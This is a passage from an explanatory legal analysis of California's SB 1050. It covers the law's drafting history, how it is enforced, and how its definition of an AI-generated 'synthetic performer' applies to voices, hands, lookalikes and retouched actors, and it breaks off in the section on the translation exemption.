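# California SB 1050: what counts as a "synthetic performer" and which advertisements must disclose one

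## What SB 1050 is and why it was passed

Senate Bill 1050 (SB 1050) is a California consumer protection law about advertisements that feature AI-generated people. Anyone who creates an audio or video advertisement and has it published must include a clear and conspicuous disclosure if the advertisement prominently uses a synthetic performer. If a court finds that an advertisement breaks this rule, or orders its creator to stop publishing it, any advertising medium that receives the order must take the advertisement down in California.

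Several of these terms are defined by statute. A synthetic performer is a digital figure, voice or representation, made at least partly with generative AI, that realistically seems to be a human performing and is not recognizable as an identifiable real person. Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, video or audio resembling its training data. A clear and conspicuous disclosure is one that is hard to miss and that a reasonable consumer would notice and understand in the medium where it appears. An advertising medium is a broadcaster, platform, streaming service, ad network, publisher or other entity that makes advertisements available to Californians and can take them down.

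Suppose a skincare company generates a video of a woman who does not exist praising its cream. From 1 January 2027, SB 1050 will require the company to include a notice such as "no human performer is depicted" if it runs the video in California.

The law adds one section, 17610, to California's Business and Professions Code. GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) reproduces the chaptered text, the bill's final wording after signature.

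### Passage and effective date

State Senator Angelique Ashby, a Democrat from Sacramento, introduced the bill on 12 February 2026. SAG-AFTRA, the US union of screen actors and broadcast performers, sponsored it. (In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside organization that promotes it, not the legislator who introduces it.) Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said that SAG-AFTRA had helped write the language, according to the Governor of California's press release on the signing, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026).

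The bill passed both houses easily. LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026) lists a first Senate vote of 38 to 0 on 28 May. The Assembly amended the bill and passed it by 66 to 7 on 31 August, and the Senate approved the amended version the same day by 40 to 0. That was the last day of the legislative session, as the lawyers Jablon and Malouf noted in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next* (2026). California was the second state to pass a law on synthetic performers, after New York, whose law had been in force since June, according to ABC News' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1050 at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters on 16 September, and it became Chapter 246 of the Statutes of 2026.

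The bill faced more opposition outside the Legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, lists three national advertising associations as opponents. The Motion Picture Association, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet were among those that opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) quotes the advertising industry's complaint that the law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech."

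Legislators rewrote the bill several times, which still causes confusion because many published summaries describe a draft. The February version covered figures made with any "computational techniques", a phrase broad enough to include older visual effects. In April Ashby agreed to leave out audio-only advertisements, but she put them back in June, so a summary from the spring may be wrong about them. The August amendments added the word "prominently", which narrows the whole duty, so a summary from June will make the law look broader than it is.

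The chaptered text contains no effective date, so California's default rule applies. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 9600*, a statute from a regular session takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day period that starts at enactment. SB 1050 was enacted on 16 September 2026, so the 90 days end on 15 December and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is not one of the statutes that take effect immediately, which are those that call elections, levy taxes, fund the state's usual expenses or carry an urgency clause.

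Capitol Weekly's *Effective versus operative dates of statutes* distinguishes the date a statute takes effect from its "operative" date, when its requirements begin to bind, which the Legislature may choose. SB 1050 has no separate operative date, so the duty to disclose begins when the statute takes effect, on 1 January 2027. Satellifacts' *Californie / Loi : les publicités produites par IA devront le mentionner* (2026), a French trade report, also gives January 2027. SB 1050 has no transition rule for advertisements that companies made before that date and continue to run after it.

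Little seems to have happened since the signing. As of 21 October, CalMatters' *SB 1050* (2026) listed no action on the bill after 16 September, and news outlets do not appear to have reported any lawsuit over the law by early December. Section 17610 does not direct any agency to write regulations, so advertisers preparing for January have mainly the statute and the legislative record to work from.

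### The gap in earlier law

California law already made a company liable for knowingly using a person's name, voice or likeness in an advertisement without consent. Newer statutes cover digital replicas, which are highly realistic computer-generated versions of a real, identifiable person's voice or likeness. All of these laws depend on a real person having a claim, but when the performer is invented, nobody can give consent or sue. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050* (2026), an analysis of the February draft, found that state law did not regulate AI-generated images of a human that do not depict any particular person.

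SB 1050 requires a visible notice in advertisements, which California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 does not. The 2024 act's main duties fall on the companies that build generative AI systems. They must embed a hidden record of origin, which software can detect, in the images, video and audio that their systems produce. As passed, the act also required them to offer users a visible label, which users could decline. A 2026 law extends the act to smaller developers and, according to the law firm blog Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026), focuses more on embedded disclosures than on visible ones.

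The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited "Tilly Norwood", an entirely AI-generated "actress" that appeared in 2025, as an example of an invented performer. According to the committee, the character had a social media following, a contract with a talent agency, a profile in *The New York Times* and parts in several advertisements and videos. Its creator promoted it as the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman. Hollywood reacted angrily, and SAG-AFTRA objected that Tilly Norwood was "not an actor" and that the program behind the character had been trained on the work of countless performers without their permission or any payment.

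The character Tilly Norwood is a clear example of what the Legislature had in mind, but SB 1050 would cover the character only in an advertisement. Much of the anger in Hollywood was about acting jobs, and the law does not regulate casting. It places no duty on a studio that puts a synthetic performer in a film, although SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement with the studios requires producers to notify the union and bargain with it first.

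The Senate Judiciary Committee cited examples closer to advertising, taken from a *New York Times* article on computer-generated influencers. Lil' Miquela, a character with 2.4 million followers, has fronted campaigns for Calvin Klein and Prada and earns about $73,920 per post. Lu of Magalu, the face of a Brazilian retailer, earns $34,320. These figures show that invented people can sell things on a commercial scale, but not that audiences mistake them for real people. Miquela dates from 2016 and predates today's generative AI tools, so some such characters may not meet the law's definition.

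### Two purposes

Supporters of the law usually argued both that consumers should know when an ad uses a synthetic performer and that human performers should not lose work to software without anyone noticing.

Supporters said SB 1050 would protect both consumers and workers. At the signing, Newsom said Californians should know "when the person selling them something isn't a person at all." He also spoke of protecting workers in an entertainment industry that AI is transforming, and his office put workers before the disclosure rule in the headline of its press release. Ashby described the bill as "protecting consumers from false advertising and disallowing AI to replace real people". SAG-AFTRA told legislators that "People deserve to know who is selling to them" and that disclosure would give advertisers and consumers a clear choice about replacing human performers. In the governor's press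 release, Crabtree-Ireland described the law as one step towards ensuring that companies do not use AI "at the expense of human creativity and consent."

Ashby's second phrase overstates what the chaptered text does. Section 17610 does not stop an advertiser from replacing an actor with a synthetic performer, and one of its provisions rules out any reading that would restrict the creation or distribution of synthetic content. Any protection for performers is indirect and depends on some consumers disliking the label, or on some advertisers preferring to hire a person to avoid it. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought it plausible that shoppers would want to consider whether a company uses real actors, but neither it nor the Assembly's privacy committee cited evidence that such a label changes what people buy or whom advertisers hire.

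The findings that the Legislature enacted with the law mention only the first purpose. They refer to the consumer's "substantial interest in knowing" and to preventing deceptive advertising, but not to jobs. This is probably because of the First Amendment, under which courts more readily allow a state to require statements in advertising when those statements are factual and serve to prevent deception. The findings accordingly describe the label as "a purely factual commercial disclosure".

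### The two laws behind it

SB 1050 has no enforcement system of its own. It relies on two much older California statutes.

California's False Advertising Law (Business and Professions Code section 17500 and following) makes it a misdemeanor for a business trying to sell something to make or spread a statement that it knows or should know is untrue or misleading. SB 1050 provides that a violation of its own rule "constitutes a violation of Section 17500". Read literally, this means the missing disclosure is enough, without separate proof that the advertisement misled anyone. Much of the opposition to the bill was about this provision.

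The Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 and following, is California's general law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its ban on unlawful practices covers conduct that other statutes forbid, and any breach of the False Advertising Law automatically violates it. Most SB 1050 cases would reach court under this law. The Attorney General, district attorneys and certain city and county lawyers can ask a judge to stop a practice and to impose civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private person can sue only after losing money because of the practice, and can obtain an injunction or get the money back, but not damages. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected public prosecutors to bring almost all the cases under SB 1050.

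### The tests an advertisement must meet

The duty to disclose arises only when an advertisement meets every one of five tests:

1. **Performer.** The advertisement includes a digital figure, voice or representation, made at least partly with generative AI, that realistically seems to be a human performing.
2. **Identity.** The performer is not recognizable as any identifiable real person.
3. **Type of advertisement.** The message is in audio, video or audiovisual form, and its maker intends it, or could reasonably expect it, to induce a purchase of goods or services.
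4. **Prominence.** The use of the performer fits at least one of the three descriptions in the law's definition of "prominently".
5. **No exemption.** The advertisement falls outside the exemption for films, games and other expressive works, which carries a condition, and outside the exemption for AI that only translates a human performer's speech or provides accessibility features.

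## What makes a digital figure or voice a synthetic performer

Section 17610(a)(6) defines a synthetic performer in a single sentence, and a figure or voice must meet every part of it. The next section covers the closing words, which exclude anyone recognizable as an "identifiable natural person".

Some cases are easy to classify. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of the 16 June hearing, Shane Gusman, speaking for SAG-AFTRA, gives the example of an acne cream advertisement in which a synthetic teenager's skin makes a miraculous recovery. If the teenager looks real and came from a video generator, the teenager meets every part of the definition.

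Other cases are harder because section 17610 defines generative AI but not "figure", "representation", "realistic" or "performance". No court has interpreted these words. Where their ordinary meaning doesn't settle a case, the best evidence of what they mean is the Legislature's findings and the changes it made to the wording.

### Four versions of the definition

| Version | Technology | What the figure or voice had to be like | Kind of performance |
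|---|---|---|---|
| February | AI, machine learning or "computational techniques" | "Human-like" | None required |
| April | Same as February | "Human-like", and giving the impression of a human performance | Audiovisual or visual |
| June | Generative AI only | Same as April | Audio, audiovisual or visual |
| August (final) | Generative AI only | Giving a "realistic impression" of a human performance | Audio, audiovisual or visual |

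The February version of the bill had no realism test. It covered any "human-like" figure, voice or representation made using AI, machine learning or "computational techniques", according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's 6 April analysis, *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026). A grocery chain would have had to label commercials featuring an animated cartoon shopkeeper. Opponents told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the wording did not distinguish generative AI from "long-standing production technologies".

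In April the Senate added a requirement that the figure seem to the audience to be "engaging in an audiovisual and/or visual performance of a human performer". The wording is close to that of New York's law, which the Motion Picture Association had asked legislators to follow. The change probably excluded the cartoon shopkeeper, since few viewers would think they were watching a human perform, but it left the list of technologies as broad as before. The definition still included the word "voice", but the performance now had to be visual or audiovisual and audio-only advertisements were exempt, so it was unclear whether an AI voice-over in a video that showed only the product would count.

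The June amendments replaced the list of technologies with "generative AI" and defined that term. They also brought audio advertisements back into the bill and added "audio" to the kinds of performance, which removed the confusion about voices. The figure still had to be "human-like", and the impression did not yet have to be "realistic".

LegiScan lists two further sets of amendments, on 13 and 19 August. After these, the bill used "realistic impression" instead of "human-like". A cartoon person with two arms, a face and a human voice is human-like but not realistic. An advertiser who relies on a summary with the older wording may therefore label advertisements that the law does not cover.

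Summaries that define a synthetic performer as a "human-like" figure describe an earlier draft of the bill. The mistake is easy to make because Ashby's explanation of the bill, which several committee analyses reprint, also uses the phrase. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Arts, Entertainment, Sports, and Tourism* (2026), a transcript from 23 June, shows the bill being introduced to that committee in the same terms.

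### "Digital figure, voice, or representation"

The word "or" means any one of the three is enough. A voice can therefore be a synthetic performer without a body, as the reference to an "audio" performance confirms. In its letter of 8 June, *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), the trade group TechNet asked legislators to delete "voice" because the bill then exempted audio-only advertisements. Legislators kept the word and removed the exemption.

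Suppose an artist draws a bear by hand for a cereal commercial, and the company uses a machine to generate a voice for it that sounds like a human actor. The drawn bear is not a synthetic performer, but the voice appears to be one. The text makes clear that a voice alone can qualify, though it is an inference that a court would assess the voice separately from the drawing. The company could argue that the drawing and voice form one "representation", which nobody would mistake for a human. That argument is weak because it would make the word "voice" redundant whenever a voice accompanies a picture. Audiences also know that actors normally voice cartoons, so a natural-sounding voice suggests a human performer even when the picture does not.

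"Representation" is the loosest of the three words and seems meant to cover anything that is neither quite a figure nor quite a voice. A representation must still give the impression of an audio or visual performance, so a written review by an invented customer does not qualify, though other advertising law may forbid it. The word "digital" excludes puppets and shop mannequins.

### "In whole or in part"

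This wording sets no minimum for how much of a performer must be made with generative AI. If animators build a figure's body with conventional software and then generate its face with AI, generative AI has made part of the figure, and whether it counts as a synthetic performer depends on the other parts of the definition.

"Synthetic performer" describes a figure, voice or representation in an advertisement, regardless of how much of the rest AI generated. A real cook in an AI-generated kitchen is not a synthetic performer. Neither is an actor who reads a chatbot-written script, because the AI produced the words and not the voice.

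The definition's grammar leaves unclear what must create the realistic impression. The final text reads "using generative artificial intelligence that creates the realistic impression", with no comma before "that". The natural reading is that the figure creates the impression, but an advertiser could argue that the generative AI must create it. On the advertiser's reading, a lifelike figure made with conventional animation software would fall outside the definition even if the animators had used generative AI to make the pattern on its shirt. The drafting history favors the natural reading, since the April and June versions referred to the impression that "the asset" was performing, and the asset was the figure. But the advertiser's reading avoids the odd result that a generated shirt pattern turns an animated character into a synthetic performer.

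### Generative AI

Under section 17610(a)(4), the AI system must be able to generate "derived synthetic content" that "emulates the structure and characteristics of the system's training data". The wording is nearly identical to that of AB 2013, a 2024 California law that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in its analysis. Section 17610 does not define AI itself. The committee also quoted AB 2885, another 2024 law, which describes AI as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". Section 17610 does not refer to that law, but a court would probably find its definition useful.

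The words "training data" are mainly what separates generative AI from older software in the definition. A conventional program follows rules a programmer wrote, while a generative model learns from examples such as photographs, film or recorded speech. As the committee described the process, developers break the examples into small units they can represent as numbers, show the model an incomplete sequence and have it predict the next unit. If the prediction is wrong, the training process adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model. After many repetitions, the model can reliably imitate the material. Many image and video generators instead learn by removing noise from pictures, but they also imitate their training data and so meet the definition.

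**Computer animation.** The definition excludes a realistic human figure that animators made without generative AI. In conventional computer animation, artists model the body, paint its skin, place the lights and set the movements, and software calculates the picture. The early images of Lil' Miquela are an example. The *New York Times* article that two Senate committees quoted describes Miquela and similar influencers as "created through artificial intelligence", which is misleading for those images. The February draft would have covered them as a product of "computational techniques", but the final text does not, even if viewers think they show a real person. If the company that runs the character now uses generative AI to create its face, voice or videos, new advertisements could meet the definition.

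The final wording can therefore treat two identical-looking advertisements differently because of the software used to make them. This is hard to reconcile with the Legislature's finding about the consumer's interest in knowing, since a viewer who mistakes an animated woman for a real one is equally mistaken whatever software produced her. The narrower wording was meant to exclude ordinary production tools, but it also excludes conventional digital humans.

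It also means that watching an advertisement may not be enough to prove a violation, because someone has to show which tools the maker used. The hidden record that the AI Transparency Act requires could help by identifying the AI system and when it created or altered the content. But a record attached to a whole video would not necessarily show whether the AI made the performer or only the kitchen.

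**Synthetic speech.** Some of the oldest text-to-speech programs calculate sound from rules about how the mouth and throat shape it. They have no training data, so the definition excludes them. A later method cuts up recordings of one speaker and joins the pieces into new sentences. The recordings serve more as parts than as training data, so the definition probably excludes this method too, though the statute does not address it. A modern neural system fits the definition because it learns from recorded speech and produces new audio that imitates it. Statistical systems, which came between these two methods, also learned from recordings but sounded flat and buzzing. A court might count them as generative AI, but most of their output would fail the realism test.

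Modern synthetic voices often pass that test. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, told the Assembly's arts committee that people who hear audio-only content "have no idea if they're listening to a human or synthetic voice". He said a national radio network had replaced the voice talent on more than 100 stations with AI. Friedlander represents people who lose work to these systems, and he cited no listening test. But committee members who supported the bill also assumed in their discussion that listeners could be unsure.

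**Editing tools.** In a June letter, TechNet objected that the definition would cover color correction, motion stabilization and image sharpening. Editors use these tools on most commercials, and many of the tools contain algorithms, but they do not produce an artificial human. TechNet blamed the combination of "in part" with "computational techniques". This was a fair reading of the April text, at least for the technology requirement, although a sharpened video of a recognizable actor would not have met the identity test.

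The June amendments, made three days after the letter, removed "computational techniques". At the hearing on 16 June, Robert Boykin of TechNet thanked Ashby and the committee for aiming the bill at generative AI instead of routine production tools. TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2026), which urged Assembly members to vote no in August, criticized the bill's treatment of prominence, audio advertisements and enforcement, but no longer mentioned color correction or sharpening.

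The final text fully resolves the objection for conventional tools, because a filter that increases the contrast along edges does not generate content from training data. It resolves the objection less fully for newer tools that sharpen a blurred face by adding plausible but invented detail, because these can contain generative models and the definition still includes the words "in part". The test in section 17610(a)(4) is also what a system "can generate", so a system may count as generative AI even when an editor uses it for a minor edit.

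If an editor runs footage of an unknown actor through one of these tools, the best argument against a label is that a camera created the figure and the software only touched it up. SB 1050 uses only the word "created", whereas New York's definition also includes material that a computer has "modified". The argument is an inference from that wording, and it gets weaker as the software changes more of the face. The Assembly committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told the hearing that the bill "wouldn't include Photoshop". That is right for Photoshop's traditional functions but too broad for the product as a whole, which has had generative features since 2023.

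### "Realistic impression"

TechNet had proposed replacing "human-like" with "highly-realistic", meaning "convincingly indistinguishable from natural persons". The Legislature accepted a realism test but left out "highly", which California's digital replica laws use. The threshold is therefore probably lower than TechNet wanted. A generated spokesman whose teeth look slightly wrong in one shot can still give a realistic impression of a man speaking to a camera.

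The definition does not specify whose impression counts, but the findings refer to the use of a performer in a way that "could reasonably be interpreted as a human performance". This suggests that the standard is a reasonable viewer or listener, not an expert looking for flaws. The advertiser's intention seems not to matter, because the test is what the figure "creates", whereas New York's test is what the figure "is intended to create".

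It is less clear whether the definition covers a performer widely known to be artificial, such as Tilly Norwood. A "realistic impression" of a human performance could mean a close imitation, even if viewers know it is artificial. Or it could mean that viewers must be likely to believe a human is performing.

The change of wording in August supports the first reading, close imitation, because "the realistic impression of" something describes a likeness, while "the impression that" something is happening describes a belief. The finding about what viewers could reasonably interpret as human supports the second reading. Close imitation seems the better reading of the operative text and is certainly the safer one for an advertiser, but a court could adopt the second.

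At the June hearing, Assemblymember Carl DeMaio, who voted against the bill, asked what harm there would be if Daffy Duck endorsed a product. Bauer-Kahan, presenting the bill for Ashby, replied that "Daffy Duck would not be covered" because the bill was limited to generative AI and the image had to create "the realistic impression of a human performer".

The bill did not yet support the second reason. The version before the committee that day still used "human-like" and an unqualified "impression", and "realistic" was added two months later. One legislator's remark about an earlier draft would not carry much weight in court, but the final text now supports her answer. A drawn duck is not a realistic human performance, even if an AI system drew it, and neither is a human character in a flat or exaggerated style. The doubtful cases are figures like those in recent video games, which have lifelike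 skin and movement but which many viewers would still recognize as animation.

A stylized android should also fall outside the definition. Jablon and Malouf summarize the final wording as covering "a realistic but nonexistent likeness, not a stylized android". The statute does not mention androids, so this is the lawyers' inference, though a sound one for a machine with a metal face and visible joints. An android with ordinary skin and hair may be covered if viewers would see a person, even if the script calls the character a robot.

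### "The performance of a human performer"

The last phrase concerns who seems to be performing, and a human can perform a non-human character, such as a robot or a cartoon duck. Read literally, the definition could cover a generated android that looks like an actor in costume, or an AI-generated duck voice that sounds like a human voice actor. Bauer-Kahan's assurance about Daffy Duck would then hold for his image but not necessarily for his voice. A court might well think this reading goes beyond the law's purpose, but SAG-AFTRA's members do perform such roles, and the text doesn't require the character to be human.

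A purely "visual" performance is enough, so a generated woman who silently drives a car can qualify. Section 17610 does not specify how much a figure must do. Advertisers pay people to walk, pose and smile for the camera, so these are probably performances. A generated face that appears for a second in a framed photograph on a desk is harder to call a performance.

One of the two examples in TechNet's letter was an advertisement with blurry AI-generated figures in the background to suggest a lifestyle. Blur does not make the figures unrealistic, because real people in the background of a shot are often out of focus too. If such an advertisement needs no label, it is more likely because the figures are not prominent.

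The other example was an AI-generated hand "faithfully modeling the advertised product". TechNet thought such a hand needed an exemption and proposed one for performers that have an "illustrative or thematic" purpose and make no material claim about the product. The Legislature did not adopt that exemption, but it did adopt one for accessibility features, which TechNet had requested in the same part of the letter.

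A hand alone more likely than not counts as a synthetic performer, though the text does not settle the question. A hand is a "representation", it can look entirely real, and human hand models do the job of holding products for the camera. The case for coverage is stronger because the Legislature deleted "human-like", the word that best supported an argument that the figure had to resemble a complete human being. The rejected exemption supports coverage only weakly, since legislators may turn down an amendment because they think it unnecessary. Against coverage, the phrase "a human performer who" suggests a whole person, and many people would not call holding a jar a performance.

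## Where real people fall: copies, lookalikes and altered performances

A realistic figure made by a video generator is not a synthetic performer if it is recognizable as a real person. Section 17610(a)(6) covers only a performer "who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural person". (In law, a natural person is a human being as opposed to a company.) An AI copy of a film star therefore needs no label under SB 1050. Other California laws deal with copies of real people, mainly by requiring the person's consent.

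### From origin to recognition

The February draft excluded any figure "based on, derived from, or intended to depict" a particular identifiable person from the definition of a synthetic performer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. This made the law easy to avoid. An advertiser could have scanned an actor, altered her face until she was unrecognizable, and run the result without a label because the figure was still derived from a particular person.

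The April amendments made recognition the test instead. The disguised actor now counted as a synthetic performer because nobody could recognize her. The change also removed an argument advertisers might have made, that every generated face is "derived from" real people because generative AI learns from material that includes them. Under the final text, the training data does not matter unless somebody's identity shows in the result.

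For a few months, the test referred to performers rather than people. The June version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, excluded anyone recognizable as an "identifiable natural performer". Read literally, it required a label for a copy of a dentist, even if her patients recognized her, but not for a copy of a professional actor. The final text treats the two alike. LegiScan lists no amendments between 11 June and 13 August, so the wording must have changed in one of the two August rounds of amendments.

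The new wording may have come from SB 1146, a bill on health advertisements. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1146* gives that bill's definition of "synthetic performer", which already used "identifiable natural person" and otherwise nearly matches the final text of SB 1050. SB 1146 would have required disclosure of digital replicas, as well as synthetic performers, that appeared as health care providers. It stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 13 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026). Legislators therefore had a model for labeling copies of real people but did not extend it to advertising in general.

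### Who has to recognize the performer

Section 17610 does not specify whose recognition counts. A court could apply an audience test, which requires that ordinary viewers of the advertisement be able to recognize the person. Or it could apply a comparison test, which requires only that someone who knows the person, or who sees the person and the performer side by side, can tell that they match. A film star would get the same result under either test, but for almost everyone else the result depends on which test the court applies.

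California's main law on the commercial use of a person's identity is Civil Code section 3344, which GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026) reproduces as amended this year. Under its test for photographs, a person is "readily identifiable" if someone looking at the photograph "with the naked eye" can reasonably determine that it shows the person who is complaining. That person need not be famous, because the photograph can be compared with whoever sues.

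A court need not apply section 3344's naked-eye test to SB 1050. The February draft referred to section 3344, but the final text does not, and it uses "recognizable" where section 3344 has "readily identifiable". The test also would not help with voices.

The comparison test still seems the better reading. The words "any identifiable natural person" are broad, and the change from "performer" to "person" makes most sense if ordinary people count. The Assembly committee described synthetic performers as figures that "do not correspond to any particular human being", which is not true of a copy of an obscure actor. SB 1050 was also meant to cover cases in which nobody has a claim, and an obscure actor who is copied does have one.

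The best argument for the audience test is the Legislature's finding about what consumers have an interest in knowing. A viewer who has never seen the actor learns no more from a copy of her than from an invented woman. But the finding fits the statute poorly under either test, because a viewer who recognizes a copied star may also believe that the star was filmed for the advertisement.

The comparison test needs a limit because almost any realistic face will resemble one of the world's roughly eight billion people. If resemblance were enough, an advertiser facing a lawsuit could search for a real person who looked like the figure, and the definition would cover almost nothing. A court would probably require a likeness close enough that people who know the person would mistake the figure for them.

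Even with this limit, an accidental likeness may fall outside both laws. Suppose a generator happens to produce the face of a nurse in Fresno, and her friends recognize her in a mattress commercial. Under the comparison test, the figure is not a synthetic performer, so the company doesn't have to label the advertisement. The company is probably not liable to the nurse either, at least until she complains, because section 3344 applies only to someone who "knowingly" uses another person's likeness.

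A prosecutor under SB 1050 would have to show that the performer is not recognizable as anyone, and the natural defense is to name the person the figure copies. But if the advertiser did not have that person's consent, this defense supplies much of the evidence for a claim under section 3344.

### The laws on copies of real people

Section 3344 dates from 1971 and covers names, voices, signatures, photographs and likenesses. A parent or guardian must consent for a child. If a company knowingly uses someone's identity in advertising without consent, that person can recover $750 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus the company's profits from the use. To calculate those profits, the person has to prove only the revenue, and the company must prove its expenses. A court can add punitive damages, and the losing side pays the winner's legal fees. If a judge orders the company to withdraw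 the material, it normally has two business days to comply.

**SB 1111**, also by Senator Ashby, adds digital replicas to section 3344 by name. Newsom signed it (Chapter 862) on 30 September 2026, two weeks after SB 1050. It has no urgency clause, so it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Legislative Counsel's digest describes the addition as a clarification, which suggests that a convincing AI copy may already have counted as a "likeness". The law also specifies that impersonating someone with a digital replica can be criminal impersonation.

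SB 1111 also removes a presumption in Section 3344 that favored employers whose advertisements showed an employee incidentally. Unless there was evidence to the contrary, a court would presume that the employer's failure to obtain consent was not a knowing use of the employee's image. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111 (Ashby)* (2026) calls this rule outdated because photographs are now so easy to edit.

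Section 3344.1 defines a digital replica as a "computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or visual likeness. This includes recordings in which the person never appeared, and recordings in which they did appear if someone has "materially altered" the "fundamental character" of the performance. Ordinary copying, remixing and authorized remastering do not count. Unlike SB 1050, the definition is not limited to generative AI, so an animator's handmade double of an actor can be a digital replica.

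**AB 2602**, a 2024 law, concerns the contracts by which performers agree to digital replicas. Proskauer's *California Enacts Generative AI Law Addressing “Digital Replicas” of Performers* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists three conditions that together make a contract term unenforceable:

- The term allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.
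- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a signed document, nor a union agreement that expressly covers replicas.

The Assembly committee's shorter summary could suggest that either a vague description or a lack of representation is enough. According to Proskauer, a performer needs to show both. The rule applies to new replica performances recorded from 2025 onwards, including those in advertisements.

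AB 2602 matters most to performers with little bargaining power. The committee quotes Jennifer Rothman, a law professor, who writes that aspiring musicians, actors and models "routinely sign" long-term, sometimes perpetual, transfers of their publicity rights to get representation or a role. An advertiser that relies on such a contract may lack valid consent, in which case section 3344 applies.

**AB 1836**, also from 2024, concerns dead celebrities. According to the California Senate's *SB 1111 (Ashby)*, anyone who uses a digital replica of one in a film, show or sound recording without the necessary consent owes the greater of $10,000 or the actual damages, with some exceptions. An older part of section 3344.1, rather than AB 1836, covers ordinary advertisements, for 70 years after the celebrity's death.

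SB 1050 is not limited to living people, so a copy of James Dean should count as recognizable. A figure from before the age of film is harder to classify. If an advertisement features an AI-generated Abraham Lincoln, viewers recognize Lincoln, but they may assume that they are watching an actor play him. The statute's test is whether the "human performer" is recognizable. If the performer is the supposed actor, whom nobody could identify, the advertisement needs a label. On the simpler reading, Lincoln is an identifiable natural person and the advertisement needs no label, even though nobody is left to give consent.

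### A copied star

Suppose a well-known actress licenses her likeness to a perfume company, which generates a commercial without filming her. The company needs her consent and a contract that satisfies AB 2602, but it does not need a label under SB 1050 because viewers recognize her. If the company used an invented woman instead, it would need to label the commercial but would not need anyone's consent.

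This is hard to reconcile with some of the arguments for the bill. SAG-AFTRA's letter of support cited "hyper-realistic clones" as a reason to act. At the June hearing of the Assembly's arts committee, Tim Friedlander of the National Association of Voice Actors said that companies were already cloning voices for commercials, "sometimes without their consent and almost always without consumer awareness", according to CalMatters. Consent laws address only the complaint about consent. If the performer agrees and is recognizable, the advertiser need not tell the audience about the clone.

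Some of the bill's critics saw a stronger case for regulating copies of real people. Assemblymember Carl DeMaio told the CalMatters hearing of 16 June that he could see why the law should protect "a real person who has not consented to that speech", but not why it should regulate invented ones. TechNet and its allies wrote that they shared the goal of preventing fake endorsements and performances that "falsely imply a real person's participation". SB 1050 does not require a label on a deceptive copy of a celebrity, even though such a copy falsely implies that the celebrity took part.

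California's general advertising laws still apply, because Section 17610(d)(3) preserves existing remedies against misleading practices. If an actress's copy says she wears the perfume every day and she has never worn it, the company may be liable for the false claim, even though she licensed her face. A prosecutor would have to show that the advertisement was misleading, which SB 1050 does not require when a company omits its label.

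### Harder cases

**An unknown actor or a private person.** A company might scan a little-known actor, or its own warehouse manager, and generate a commercial from the scan. Section 3344 protects both as it protects a star, although their losses may be small. The company therefore needs consent, and it also needs a label under the audience test but not under the comparison test.

A cautious company could add a label anyway, but one of the two forms of disclosure in section 17610, "no human performer is depicted", could itself mislead people when the advertisement depicts a real employee.

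**A face blended from several people** is a synthetic performer and needs a label if it resembles none of them closely enough for anyone to recognize. The February draft might have excluded it, since the face derives from particular people. The people who supplied the features would probably have no claim under section 3344, which applies only if the company used an identifiable person's likeness, but they might have a claim under a contract. If one person's face dominates the blend and people recognize it, the figure is a copy of that person.

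**A voice trained on one actor.** Many people recognize a voice from years of commercials without knowing whose it is. The statute requires only that the performer be recognizable as an identifiable person, not that listeners know the person's name. A faithful clone that the actor's colleagues would recognize at once is therefore probably a digital replica and not a synthetic performer, so it would need the actor's consent but no label. Under the audience test, however, listeners who could not identify the actor would be entitled to a disclosure.

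If the company changes the pitch, accent and rhythm until even the colleagues cannot recognize the voice, it more clearly counts as a synthetic performer, assuming it still sounds human, and the company must disclose it. But the actor whose recordings trained the system then has a weak claim under section 3344, because the voice is no longer identifiable as theirs.

**A real actor, retouched or made younger.** If an editor uses AI to smooth a known actor's skin, the ad arguably needs no label because a camera created the figure. The identity test gives a second reason, which is that the actor remains recognizable, even if the software makes a famous 60-year-old look 30. The footage might become a digital replica, though, if the change alters the fundamental character of the performance. Making the actor appear to say new words would probably do that, but removing a blemish would not.

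Suppose the company in SAG-AFTRA's acne cream example instead films a real teenage boy with acne and uses AI to clear his skin for the "after" shot. He is recognizable, at least on the comparison test, so SB 1050 requires no label, even though his apparent result is just as false as the synthetic teenager's. A prosecutor would have to rely on ordinary false advertising law, which suits the case well because the deception concerns what the cream does.

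**A human body with a generated face.** If a company films a performer and replaces her face with an AI-generated one that belongs to nobody, the result is probably a synthetic performer, even though a human did most of the performing. The figure is partly AI-made, which is enough for the technology test, and viewers see a person who does not exist. The exception would be a performer whom people can recognize by something else, such as her voice or a distinctive tattoo. If the company instead uses a star's face, the star is recognizable and the company needs the star's consent.

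### Translation and accessibility

Section 17610(d)(5) exempts an advertisement if its use of generative AI "solely involves the language translation of a human performer or other accessibility features". A company can film an actor in English, use AI to produce a Spanish soundtrack, and run the Spanish version without a label.

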